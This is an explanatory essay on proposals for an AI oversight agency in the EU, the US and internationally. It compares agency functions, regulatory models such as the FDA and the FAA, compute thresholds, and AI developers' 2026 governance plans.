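# Proposals for an AI oversight agency, in the EU and internationally, and where AI developers stand

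## What an AI oversight agency would be

An AI oversight agency is a permanent public body whose main task is to supervise AI developers (the companies and laboratories that train AI models) or the AI systems that people use. Legislators, scholars and AI companies have proposed such bodies for about a decade, usually modelled on an existing agency for nuclear energy, aviation, medicines or finance.

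The European Parliament made an early request for an agency for robotics and AI in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider creating one. The Commission did not have to comply, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) noted, but it had to give reasons if it refused. The Parliament's summary of the resolution describes a body with a proper budget and staff that would supply EU and national authorities with technical, ethical and regulatory expertise. Such a body would advise other regulators, which would still make the decisions.

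By 2026 AI developers themselves were asking for public oversight, but they proposed bodies with quite different powers. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. Anthropic wants an agency that can test the most capable models and block a release. OpenAI would build up an existing US testing centre but doesn't address whether it should be able to block a release. Google proposes an industry-funded body to which developers would certify their own models. In a 2023 plan, Microsoft proposed a regulator that would license both models and data centres. Meta rejects any review before release.

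### Seven functions

An oversight agency can hold any of seven functions. In rising order of power, they are:

1. Gather information. The agency collects facts about models, training and accidents, either because developers volunteer them or because the law compels them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes early rules of this sort, under which a company notifies the government before a very large training run and reports on its data centres and its security.
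2. Set standards. The agency writes down how developers should test, secure or document a model. Standards can be voluntary or binding.
3. Test models. Officials, or people they appoint, examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's report. Testing by outsiders before release is pre-release evaluation, and on its own it gives nobody the power to stop anything.
4. License. The law forbids an activity until the agency permits it. A licence can apply to the training run, to the release, or to the data centre.
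5. Inspect. Officials visit premises and examine records and equipment, to check that what a developer has reported is true. For AI the premises would mostly be data centres, where Belfield would have auditors look for tampering with the chips and compare what they find with the operator's usage reports.
6. Sanction. The agency punishes a breach, most often with a fine.
7. Order a halt. The agency stops a training run or a release, or has a model withdrawn after people have begun to use it.

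Agencies with the same function can still differ greatly, and the differences matter most in licensing. In Belfield's sketch, regulators would in time have to approve each frontier training run before it starts, much as they approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The run would not go ahead unless they were satisfied that the risks were low enough. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) also calls for a licence for every frontier model, but would base it on audits by approved private firms, and an audit would count as approved once a set time had passed. A slow or understaffed agency would therefore hold up the developer under Belfield's rule but let the model through under Beier and MacCarthy's.

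A government can also order a halt without an AI agency. Beier and MacCarthy criticize a "kill switch" that the US administration imposed through its export-control powers in a case involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. They object that officials acted by letter, with no published standard to bind them. This supports giving the power to a body with rules, and the argument carries some weight even with people who would rather no one held the power, because the administration has already used it.

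### Five bodies that serve as models

Proposals for AI oversight often call for "an X for AI", where X is one of five bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are US government regulators. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that US securities brokers fund and a government commission supervises. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments.

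| Body | Gathers information | Sets standards | Tests | Licenses | Inspects | Sanctions | Orders a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes | Yes | Samples of material | No | Yes | No | No |
| FAA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FDA | Yes | Yes | Mostly reviews makers' trials | Yes | Yes | Often through the courts | Yes |
| FINRA | Yes | Yes | Exams for brokers | Its members | Yes | Yes | Can expel a firm |
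| IPCC | From published research | Methods for counting emissions | No | No | No | No | No |

Taken literally, "an FDA for AI" would keep every new model off the market until officials had approved it. "An IAEA for AI" would send inspectors to data centres but could not license models or fine anyone. The IAEA itself refers serious breaches to the UN Security Council. Some people who call for an "IAEA for AI" mean only that the body should be international, or that it should have a serious technical staff.

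The table also shows that an agency can have one strong power without having all the weaker ones. The IAEA, for example, inspects but does not license. The FAA, FDA and FINRA deal mainly with firms and individuals, whereas the IAEA and the IPCC answer to governments. An international AI agency would have to settle whether to oversee developers directly or only check on the states that oversee them.

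### Frontier models and training computation

Most proposals apply to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, rather than to ordinary software. Legislators have mostly identified frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them.

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a language model at

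training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, which is 10,000 times as much.

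Two training-compute thresholds recur in legislation. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, treats a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as having "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and places extra duties on the developer. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4 falls between the two, at twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

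Belfield favours counting operations because a developer knows its computing budget before training, since it has to plan and pay for the run. Tying scrutiny to dangerous capabilities would be better, but developers often discover these only after training or release, when someone may already have misused or stolen the model. If more computing reliably produces more capable models, the budget is a usable proxy for the risk. The method also spares smaller companies, as Belfield expected it to affect only five to ten of the world's biggest firms, each of which might carry out a frontier training run once or twice a year.

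Beier and MacCarthy call such thresholds arbitrary because they measure computing power and not actual risk. Belfield largely accepts that computing power is only a proxy, and adds that the case for thresholds would weaken if adding computing power improved models less, if better algorithms achieved the same ability with less of it, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites. Belfield also thought training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 20,000 times the European threshold, possible by 2030, so legislators would have to keep raising the threshold if they wanted it to cover only a few models. But Beier and MacCarthy would license "all frontier AI models", which also requires somebody to decide which models those are before any auditor has examined them. It seems more reasonable to use computing power as a first filter, to determine who must report and submit to tests, than as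 a measure of danger.

### Regulating models and regulating uses

The same language model can be part of a hiring tool, a medical device and a programming assistant. Lawmakers can place duties on the company that trained the model, whatever its customers do with it, or on the people who put it to a particular use. For example, they might require the company to test whether the model can help with biological weapons, or require an employer to check that the hiring tool does not discriminate.

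EU law contains both kinds. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models under the AI Act, has powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models (the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and go into many products). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that these powers do not extend to organisations that deploy "high-risk" systems, for instance in hiring or credit. Because of this difference, the Commission's 2025 proposal to delay the duties for high-risk systems did not directly affect the powers over model providers.

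Supporters of rules at the model level argue that some dangers exist before anyone has chosen a use. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie recalls that the British Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and concedes that the case then relied heavily on abilities models might one day have. Ritchie thinks models now have such abilities, and cites Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown security vulnerabilities. A rule about how banks use AI would do little to protect a bank whose software has one of these flaws.

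In practice the division is hard to draw. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both develop models and offer them to the public, and Beier and MacCarthy note that even experts struggle to separate a model from the software that controls access to it. They would therefore place the duties on whoever provides the model to the public. Companies could then no longer pass responsibility back and forth, but the duties would not apply to a developer that kept a powerful model for internal use. Rules that begin with the training run, like Belfield's, would cover that case.

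### What exists in December 2026

Four public bodies already do part of this work.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from model developers, evaluate their models, require corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now uses that longer name for the center, probably because a directive of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to change their AI terminology. The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) describes the directive.

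The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, studies the risks of advanced AI and tests models with their developers' consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. A month earlier, the responsible minister had defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

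The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

Only the AI Office can punish a developer, and none of the four issues licences.

### Timeline

- 16 February 2017: The European Parliament asks the Commission to consider an EU agency for robotics and AI.
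- May 2023: OpenAI's leaders call for an international body like the IAEA to oversee superintelligence.
- June 2023: The European Parliament votes for an AI Act with an independent AI Office, able to own property and be sued in its own name.
- November 2023: The UK founds its institute, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).
- 24 January 2024: The Commission creates the AI Office by its own decision, a date that Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) gives.
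- June 2025: The US Commerce Secretary re-establishes the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, by NIST's account.
- 26 August 2025: The United Nations establishes its scientific panel on AI.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI adds Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports.
- 2 August 2026: The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models.
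- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information, the subject of Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic delays its next frontier model by six weeks and urges federal pauses in training, reports Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

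## One AI regulator or many existing ones

Many of the tasks people now give AI systems already have a regulator. In the United States, the FDA reviews medical devices, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces laws against workplace discrimination, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that deceive consumers. A government that wants more control over AI can give these regulators more staff and clearer powers, or it can create a single agency that covers AI in every field. Several developers and scholars now prefer a mixture, with a new body for frontier models and existing regulators for everything else.

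### An "FDA for algorithms"

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, made an influential early case for a single agency. In a short blog post, *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2016) proposed an agency that could keep especially complex and risky algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. Tutt (2017) developed the idea in a law article of the same title.

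Tutt's argument starts from how machine learning fails. IBM's Watson computer answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and its engineers could offer several explanations but could not say which was right. Tutt thought such errors would become common in cars, surgery and power grids. Drugs are similar because nobody can reliably predict a new compound's side effects without controlled trials.

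Tutt's agency would leave most algorithms alone, set standards for some, require disclosure for others and require approval before sale only for the most dangerous. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, would have to show with 95% confidence that the car would be in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the rate on American roads in 2012. Even a car with no fatal accidents would need about 265 million miles of driving to pass. The agency could also approve an algorithm for limited use, such as cruise control on highways.

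Tutt was less clear about what would happen to the existing regulators. At one point in the article he allowed them to keep primary responsibility for particular technologies, but later he gave the new agency ultimate authority over the safety of algorithms in every kind of product.

Tutt wanted Congress to act on algorithms before they caused disasters like those that led it to strengthen drug regulation. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for toxicity, and more than 100 people died, most of them children. In 1938 Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. It tightened the rules on trials after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world.

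The comparison with FDA drug approval fits a driving algorithm better than a language model. A drug trial tests one compound for one condition, and a driving algorithm has one task, but a chatbot's users decide what to use it for. Proposals for FDA-style regulation still multiplied once chatbots became popular. Carpenter (2024) lists several, including a licensing proposal with the slogan "safe before sale".

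### The debate of 2023

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI rules. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) contains the whole exchange. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for much more powerful future systems and that current models did not need it.

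Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of the industry, wanted a cabinet-level organisation that would review products for safety before they reached about 100 million people and could recall them afterwards. He argued that there were too many risks, and that the field moved too fast and was too technical, for each existing agency to deal with its own part.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be an agency for AI, Montgomery answered "I don't think so". Senator Cory Booker later asked if Montgomery could imagine a need for a specialised, nimble agency on top of existing rules, and Montgomery said "absolutely". The concession was limited, because Montgomery went on to speak only of Congress having the skills and resources to regulate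 uses and understand new risks.

The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the supporters of an agency. Senator Josh Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent of the companies, and suggested letting people who had been harmed sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. According to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, Welch and Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill two days later for a Digital Platform Commission that would oversee AI along with other digital technology.

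On 25 May 2023, Microsoft published *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), which divides the industry into three layers. Existing agencies and courts would learn to handle AI and apply existing law to applications, where AI affects people's safety and rights most directly. A new agency would license highly capable models, and the data centres that train and run them would have duties of their own. According to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also wanted the agency to define which models were powerful enough to need a licence.

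Google disagreed in June, in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke approach" instead, according to Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*. The hub, a technical body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes measurement and technology standards, would advise each industry's regulators, who would oversee AI. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* pointed out that NIST lacks enforcement authority, and reported that the advocacy group Consumer Reports preferred to put the FTC in charge.

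In September 2023 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing, published a framework for an AI law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. People harmed by AI would also have a right to sue, as Hawley had suggested in May. Microsoft responded in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, welcoming many of the framework's principles but asking for more attention to AI's opportunities. Congress did not enact the framework.

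Microsoft, IBM and Google all wanted existing law to govern most applications. They disagreed about whether the most capable general models needed their own regulator.

### The argument for a single agency

The case for a dedicated agency rests on four premises:

1. AI poses some risks that no present regulator covers.
2. Judging those risks takes expertise that few people have.
3. A government gets more from scarce experts by putting them in one place.
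4. Legislatures change statutes too slowly, so a body with the power to write rules has to keep them up to date.

Therefore, the argument concludes, the legislature should create one expert body with rule-making power over AI.

Critics of a single AI regulator argue that rules should address particular uses of AI, because AI is a general technology and its harm comes from those uses. They add that much of this harm is already illegal. Brookings quotes Lina Khan, then head of the FTC: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

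One answer, which Hirono gave at the hearing, is that people can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud, so it is hard to see how a regulator could sort models by use. Rules about use also work mainly on people who have something to lose by breaking them. An employer or a hospital will usually obey such a rule, but a criminal who wants a model's help with an attack won't. For that kind of harm, the developer may be the only party a regulator can reach in time. The critics therefore seem right about most business uses of AI but wrong about dangerous abilities that anyone can misuse.

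Blumenthal warned that even if Congress created ten new agencies, the companies would "run circles around" them unless the agencies had enough scientists. Tutt argued for concentrating the talent in one agency, which could recruit better than ten agencies or fifty states could.

Someone who understands neural networks may know little about lending or surgery, a point Google made about finance and health care, according to Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, adds in *An American Approach to AI Governance* that existing regulators can fit AI rules to the other rules of their industry. It cites the legal scholars Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq, who doubt that a single regulator for a general-purpose technology would be politically effective or even constitutional. SCSP admits, however,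 that existing regulators date from another technological era and may need new staff, equipment and training.

Tutt's best reply is about motivation, and it borrows from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's case for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Before the CFPB existed, bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but cared more about the banks' profits, while the FTC wanted to protect borrowers but lacked the authority. Tutt expected the same mismatch with AI, because each agency would be responsible for only a small part of it. Agencies might also set conflicting rules, for example for the same algorithm in a car and in a drone.

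The CFPB has since also become an example in the case against a single regulator, because a hostile administration can disable a government's experts and powers all at once if they are in one place. In February 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop nearly all their work, and much of the federal supervision of consumer finance stopped for a time.

Scarce expertise is a reason to put the experts together, but they could work in an advisory hub like the one Google proposed. They would need regulatory powers only if the other agencies ignored their advice or had no authority to act on it.

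A new agency's responsibilities would often overlap with an existing agency's, and a company could face two sets of forms and two inspections. Tutt accepted the overlap, noting that American agencies often regulate the same field and that some competition between them may be healthy. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* focuses more on distraction, warning that FDA-style approval could turn into "check-box certification" and draw attention away from enforcement that existing agencies could already carry out.

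Welch told the hearing that Congress could not possibly keep up with technology, and concluded that it needed an agency. But existing agencies can also write rules, and they already have offices, staff and legal powers. Montgomery did not want action on present risks to wait for a new body. The FDA's history gives some support to this worry, since it took Congress from 1906 to 1962, and two disasters, to give the agency most of its present powers over drugs.

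A new agency may also lock early mistakes into its rules. For example, Tutt's scale of algorithms, which runs from simple programs to self-improving ones, classes any algorithm that can pass a Turing test (pass for human in conversation) as "Sentient". Chatbots can now do this, and hardly anyone would choose that test today to decide which models need a regulator. A law article whose abstract appears on the blog barnoldlaw (2020) goes further, arguing that AI's speed, complexity and unpredictability strain the usual methods of administrative law, so both industry regulators and an "FDA for algorithms" would be of limited use.

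Supporters answer that an agency can correct a bad rule more easily than Congress can amend a statute. Brookings wants an agency that revises its methods as it learns, as software companies do. Tutt added that there could be little time between when it is "too soon" to regulate AI and when it is "too late." These replies are fairly persuasive if Congress gives the agency a broad mandate and leaves the technical definitions to it, but not if Congress writes the definitions into the law.

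Risks that no existing regulator covers justify new authority over those risks only. A shortage of expertise justifies a shared staff, and the slowness of legislation justifies giving some agency, new or existing, the power to make rules. The case for a new regulator is strongest where all three conditions apply to the same risk.

### Three test cases

#### A hiring tool that discriminates

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50 of every 100 male applicants and 35 of every 100 female applicants. The women's rate is 70% of the men's. US guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of discrimination, and Tutt proposed the same figure as the standard for approving such tools. Montgomery told the senators that an employer is responsible for a discriminatory decision whether a person or a machine made it.

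Tutt showed how hard it can be to find out why a hiring tool selects some groups at lower rates than others. The cause might be a programming error, biased training data, discrimination in society at large or chance. But a regulator can compare the selection rates without knowing the cause, and it can require employers to check them. Brookings describes a New York City law that makes employers tell applicants about such tools and submit the tools to outside audits.

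Existing law seems adequate here if somebody enforces it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal results rather than intent. A new AI agency would be no better able to enforce the law unless it were independent of the president.

#### A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice

Blumenthal was troubled that chatbots would answer questions about drug interactions, and Marcus asked for "really tight regulation" of medical and psychiatric advice. The FDA has the doctors and the experience with trials to judge such answers. But its authority depends largely on what a maker intends a product to do. Software sold to diagnose disease is a medical device, but a general chatbot may not be, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

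An AI agency would have authority over the chatbot but would need to hire doctors. It would probably be quicker to extend the FDA's authority and lend it people who can test language models. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) similarly proposes applying existing laws to chatbots and amending some of them, for instance to require a set response when a child asks about self-harm. Hawley's lawsuits would also help, since a patient could seek compensation without waiting for a regulator, though only after the harm.

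#### A model that finds software vulnerabilities at scale

Existing regulators are weakest in dealing with a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which may put banks, hospitals and power companies at risk at once. The regulators of these sectors can tell them to repair their software, but none supervises the company that trained the model. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy, because a criminal whom the victim may never identify would directly cause the damage.

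Marcus saw an early form of the problem in AutoGPT, a program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. He wanted an outside agency to be satisfied about the security risks before anyone released such a product. The need to check products before release, with staff who understand both computer security and language models, strongly favours a specialised body. Other regulators would still have to make sure that banks and hospitals install the security fixes.

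### Why many now split the field

These cases explain why many proposals now treat frontier models separately. Google, which opposed a "Department of AI" in 2023, wrote in 2026 that frontier AI and widely used AI need "different regulatory regimes". It now wants a new, industry-funded body for frontier models. Beier and MacCarthy would give the federal government sole authority over AI risks involving biological weapons and cyberattacks, and leave state consumer protection and the right to sue for damages unchanged. They also give a political reason, that attempts to override all state AI laws at once have stalled important bills.

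The split would also keep the new agency small. It would deal with a handful of developers and a short list of dangers, and would not need expertise in lending or employment. But some harms would be covered by neither the new agency nor the existing regulators.

The first gap is the harm that existing law never dealt with properly. Brookings distinguishes old abuses such as fraud, which agencies can already punish, from online harms such as loss of privacy, manipulation and misinformation, which have had no effective oversight in the United States. AI makes these online harms worse. Existing law does little about them, and a frontier agency focused on weapons and hacking would have no reason to address them.

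Smaller models are another difficulty. Altman wanted lighter rules for them but conceded that they could still cause great harm. If the frontier is defined by the best current models, a model with a dangerous ability leaves the agency's remit once better ones appear, even though more people can then obtain that ability. Google favors eventually defining the frontier by what a model can do, such as giving meaningful help with a cyberattack. This would keep these older models under supervision, but the agency would have to watch more companies every year.

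It can also be unclear who is responsible when a product is built on another company's model. If a small company builds a hiring tool on a general model, and the bias comes from that model, the employer answers for the result but cannot retrain the model. The frontier agency could not retrain it either, and would be testing for other dangers. Tutt foresaw similar disputes among those who write an algorithm, those who sell the training data and those who act on the output. Beier and MacCarthy would place duties on providers, but these would not settle the hiring case, because their proposed federal standards would at first cover only cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of human control.

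Finally, the split depends on existing regulators being able to do their part. Senator Chris Coons said at the 2023 hearing that they were short of money and lacked many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. A frontier agency could weaken them further by hiring the few specialists they need. It could instead lend its testers to the FDA or the EEOC, which is the role Google had in mind for NIST.

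## Who decides whether a model may be released

Most of the 2026 plans would have outsiders test the most capable models, but testing alone doesn't settle what should happen when a test goes badly. The plans differ on who makes the final decision about release, and on whether a model may be released if no decision has been made.

### Four designs

Under a licensing rule, a developer cannot release a model until it has convinced an agency that the model is safe enough. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a rule for advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

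OpenAI proposes a mandatory evaluation without a veto. The developer must hand the model over for testing but still decides whether to release it. The evaluator can only report and recommend.

Under a conditional prohibition, a developer may release a model unless an agency forbids it. The agency may forbid the release only if it shows that conditions written into the law are met. Anthropic's plan is mainly of this kind.

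A court-ordered halt gives the agency less power, because it can only sue and a judge decides. Anthropic lists this as an option and chose it in a draft bill it circulated in Congress in October 2026.

Under a licence, inaction keeps the model back. Under the other designs it lets the model out.

### How aviation and medicine do it

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likens frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He proposes regulation modeled on the FAA. Developers would have to put models through technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of a model that fell short.

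An aircraft manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves a design. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which safety rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for features that the existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer then shows that it meets each rule through calculation, ground tests and flight tests. For an airliner, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be expected to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The FAA can later order repairs to every aircraft of the type, or ground them all.

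A drug company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the FDA to test it on people. It may start 30 days later unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. Trials normally run through three phases, from small safety tests to large comparisons with a placebo or an existing treatment. To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA's approval. The FDA must find substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug works for a stated condition, and must judge that its benefits outweigh its risks. American drug law thus uses a conditional prohibition for trials, which involve relatively few people, and requires a licence for sale, when millions might take the drug. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline.

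Frontier AI resembles both industries in that a few large companies make the products, customers cannot judge the worst risks for themselves, and a failure may harm people who never bought anything. But the comparison is weaker in three respects.

AI has no settled safety tests. There is no method for calculating the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, as there is for calculating how often a valve will stick. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if it finds none, the testers may have asked the wrong questions. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that disputed judgement calls about releases are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. This weakens the case for licensing more than the case for prohibition, because a licence requires proof of safety, which today's tests cannot supply, while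 a prohibition requires only evidence of danger.

Developers also change models after release by issuing new versions, connecting models to new tools and adjusting the safeguards, whereas an aircraft keeps its approved design until the manufacturer applies to alter it. But gradual change has caused problems in aviation too. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a variant of a design from the 1960s. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after the second crash. A government could similarly make a company switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

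The third difference is that a model's uses are unknown in advance. The plans of 2026 partly avoid this problem by testing for a short list of catastrophic abilities and ignoring most other uses. An agency would then have to decide only whether a model gives serious help with, say, a biological weapon, not whether it is safe in general. This makes the comparison with aviation more workable, though the agency's decision would cover much less than an aircraft's certificate does.

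### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, mainly for the US federal government. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but earned $300 million from AI and spent $700 million on AI research and development, would not be covered, even if its model were as dangerous as a covered company's. An agency would review these criteria every year, and Anthropic expects that a threshold based on models' abilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

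The plan covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A covered developer would test for each and publish the results. It would also publish a safety framework and a report on its overall risks at least every six months. It would publish a "system card" describing the tests whenever it released a materially more capable model or materially weakened the safeguards. It would have 15 days to tell the agency about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model.

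Each developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would have access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, question the company, and state in a published review whether it disagrees with the company's conclusions. It would have to keep trade secrets confidential but could otherwise criticise the developer freely. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, to stop companies from seeking out lenient ones.

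The agency could act on any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards.

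It could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more covered models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, order it to restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic suggests several limits on these powers and leaves legislators to choose among them. The law might require the agency to sue for every remedy, with fast-tracked cases or provisional orders when a catastrophe is imminent. A provisional order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The law might let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. It might also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, and it might give developers a quick appeal to a judge.

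The list of violations is the most original part of the plan, but it has two weaknesses. First, if the agency may not use its own judgement, government testers who found a danger that the hired evaluator had missed could do little about it directly, except argue that the evaluator was unqualified or short of time. Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to evaluate models itself, which would solve this. Second, the words "as deployed" would let a developer argue that the fourth violation cannot occur until the model is in use. A legislature that wanted to stop launches would have to rewrite that clause.

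### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) relies on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. The law would require the most capable models to go through CAISI before public release, but only once the centre had enough experts and capacity.

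Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would examine a model's abilities, safeguards and remaining risk. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The blueprint specifies who decides, which Pielemeier and colleagues found unresolved in other OpenAI statements.

The law would also give CAISI a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI specifies neither the length of the deadline nor the threshold for coverage. Three weeks might be enough for a well-staffed centre that already knew the model's previous version, but hardly for a small one testing three companies' models at once.

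Other parts of the plan are stricter. Developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had met the safety requirements. CAISI-certified organisations would periodically assess the most advanced developers, including the models they use internally and their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had skipped a recognised evaluation. OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks, but Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own framework.

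The two companies disagree about blocking releases, but both want mandatory outside evaluation, published results, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI's argument against a veto is partly about timing, since it would add responsibilities only as CAISI gained the people and authority to carry them out. That is a fair reason to start modestly, but a less convincing reason to let a release go ahead after CAISI has found a serious danger.

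### The executive order and Meta's objection

President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on the day OpenAI published its blueprint. The order deals only with cyber risks. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. They may also work with officials to choose those partners, so that the operators of critical systems can find and fix weaknesses early.

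All of this is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the final order scaled back, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical to the earlier draft.

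The ban on licensing applies only to what agencies do under that section. Another part of the order leaves their existing legal powers unchanged, and these include export controls, as the Mythos and Fable case showed.

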